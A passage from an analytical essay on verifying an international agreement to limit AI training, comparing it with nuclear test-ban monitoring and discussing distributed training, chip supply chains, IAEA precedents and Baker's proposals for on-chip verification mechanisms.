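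Doubling the cost might not deter a government much, but having to hide five times as many sites is a bigger obstacle. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If there were 20,000 sites, and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed in a given year, there would be an 86 percent chance of at least one being exposed that year. But finding one site does not reveal the rest, and MIRI accepts that an evader could disguise the traffic between them.

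MIRI's claim that the new definition "closes the distributed training loophole" is too strong. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to a scale nobody has tried, and training methods that need less memory or communication could change the result. MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the fuller paper behind the proposal, therefore also recommends whistleblower programmes, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

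Distributed training also makes an incomplete census of chips more dangerous, because a government could buy up the uncounted chips and use them without moving them into one building.

### What one missed violation could do

A small secret nuclear test would probably have changed little, because the National Research Council thought Russia or China would need several larger tests to develop a really new strategic weapon. The treaty could therefore still serve its main purpose even if monitors missed a small explosion.

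A single hidden AI system might matter much more than a single hidden nuclear test. The War on the Rocks article notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other was roughly its equal and could destroy it. If one state could turn a lead in AI into a lasting monopoly, states would have no similar basis for restraint, and its rivals would want to be almost certain it was not cheating.

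In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons or keep its systems off networks, and the attacker could not test its plan in advance. If he is right, a government that discovered a secret AI project late would still have its nuclear deterrent. He is more worried about AI helping small groups build weapons of mass destruction, because a state's deterrent does little against such groups.

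Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. A government that thinks one hidden model could decide a war will demand better verification than Fearon would consider necessary. It might also attack a suspected project, so a false alarm could be more dangerous than it was under a test ban.

The worst case is a large hidden run, or a long series of smaller ones that ends in a new method. Either would give monitors more time to notice something than a nuclear test does, because an explosion is over in less than a second and a frontier training run lasts for months.

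Governments also improved nuclear verification after it failed. For years, IAEA inspectors concentrated on facilities that states had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to inspected ones and came close to a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. States then gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Iran, Libya and Syria had also built secret facilities that the older inspections missed, though none of these programmes produced a weapon before it was discovered or abandoned. AI monitors might not get the chance to improve if the first secret project they missed succeeded.

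Even the stronger nuclear system works slowly. In 2021 the agency was still checking for undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its wider powers. An answer that took more than a year would be of little use to a government worried about a four-month training run.

AI researchers also have less time to prepare. The seismologists who first met in Geneva in 1958 had 38 years before the comprehensive treaty opened for signature. Seismology took only about ten of those years to meet Washington's 1963 standard, but AI researchers may not get even ten.

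*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that governments might have about two years before developers work out how to train around quick measures, such as rechecking a data centre's outputs to stop hidden data from leaving. Installing these measures would take roughly one year, and developers would need at least another to get around them. Governments could use that time to build something more robust. The author is guessing at these times and adds that "all bets are off" if AI systems are already rapidly improving AI when the agreement begins.

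### Few chipmakers, and Baker's case for optimism

Supply chains give AI monitors an advantage that seismologists lacked. A state could dig a test shaft without a foreign supplier, and uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread over many countries. By contrast, a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and nearly all of those chips depend on the same few suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory.

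Chip design is concentrated too. Scher names three companies that supply the main design software: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A designer also needs technical files from the chip's manufacturer, so manufacturers see much of what their customers plan to build. Monitors could work with the software companies and manufacturers to learn who was designing a new training chip long before anyone could use it.

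Monitoring chip factories works best against a state that has to buy its chips abroad. Scher's short list of leading manufacturers includes Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, and each government could press its own company to hide production. American export controls also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot watch. Monitors would therefore need access to factories in both countries, and this approach will become less effective if more countries learn to make advanced chips. It also does little to find the millions of chips that companies already own.

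Baker makes the most careful case that the remaining problems are manageable. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, and considered rules on training that uses thousands of specialised chips. States would verify these rules through mechanisms inside the chips, such as a log of activity that shows any tampering. He compared each difficulty with what governments had accepted in nuclear agreements:

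- **Secrecy.** States would have to reveal where their data centres are and let inspectors near sensitive equipment. They have done both for nuclear sites. Researchers would first have to find ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them.
- **Cost.** Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections, including interruptions to work, at or below what states accept for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The chip mechanisms themselves would also have to be cheap enough.
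- **Law and custom.** Governments may refuse intrusive inspections that have no precedent. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all declared nuclear facilities. The two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

He therefore recommends two preparations, which he admits are "tall orders". Engineers should develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments should soon set up a limited monitoring system, with rules that let them strengthen it quickly when that becomes politically possible.

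His evidence supports the second recommendation particularly well. The strongest nuclear monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones, and none of the strongest has had a known major failure. Improvements that IAEA members could adopt by majority vote came much faster than those that every country's legislature had to ratify. An AI agreement could therefore start by monitoring a few declared data centres, if its members could extend the monitoring without negotiating a new treaty.

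The comparison is less convincing as a prediction. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if at least one successful nuclear system faced something similar or worse, but his examples come from different treaties, and no single nuclear agreement combined intrusive checks on software, a huge civilian industry and technology that changed as quickly as AI. Baker also notes that governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after seeing what they could do, while some of the dangers of AI are still speculative. Governments may not accept the same burdens until those dangers are more obvious.

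The chip mechanisms he had in mind are also not ready. In 2025, Baker and colleagues made the plan less dependent on the chips by adding off-chip sensors and human sources, but they still devoted a chapter to open problems. His calculations assume that nobody can do the forbidden training on ordinary consumer chips. More efficient methods could eventually make that assumption false, and he addresses them only in a footnote, which says that the limit should ideally change as they improve. If a halt lasts ten years or more, the hardest part of verification could become deciding how far to lower the limit and finding the smaller clusters it would then cover.
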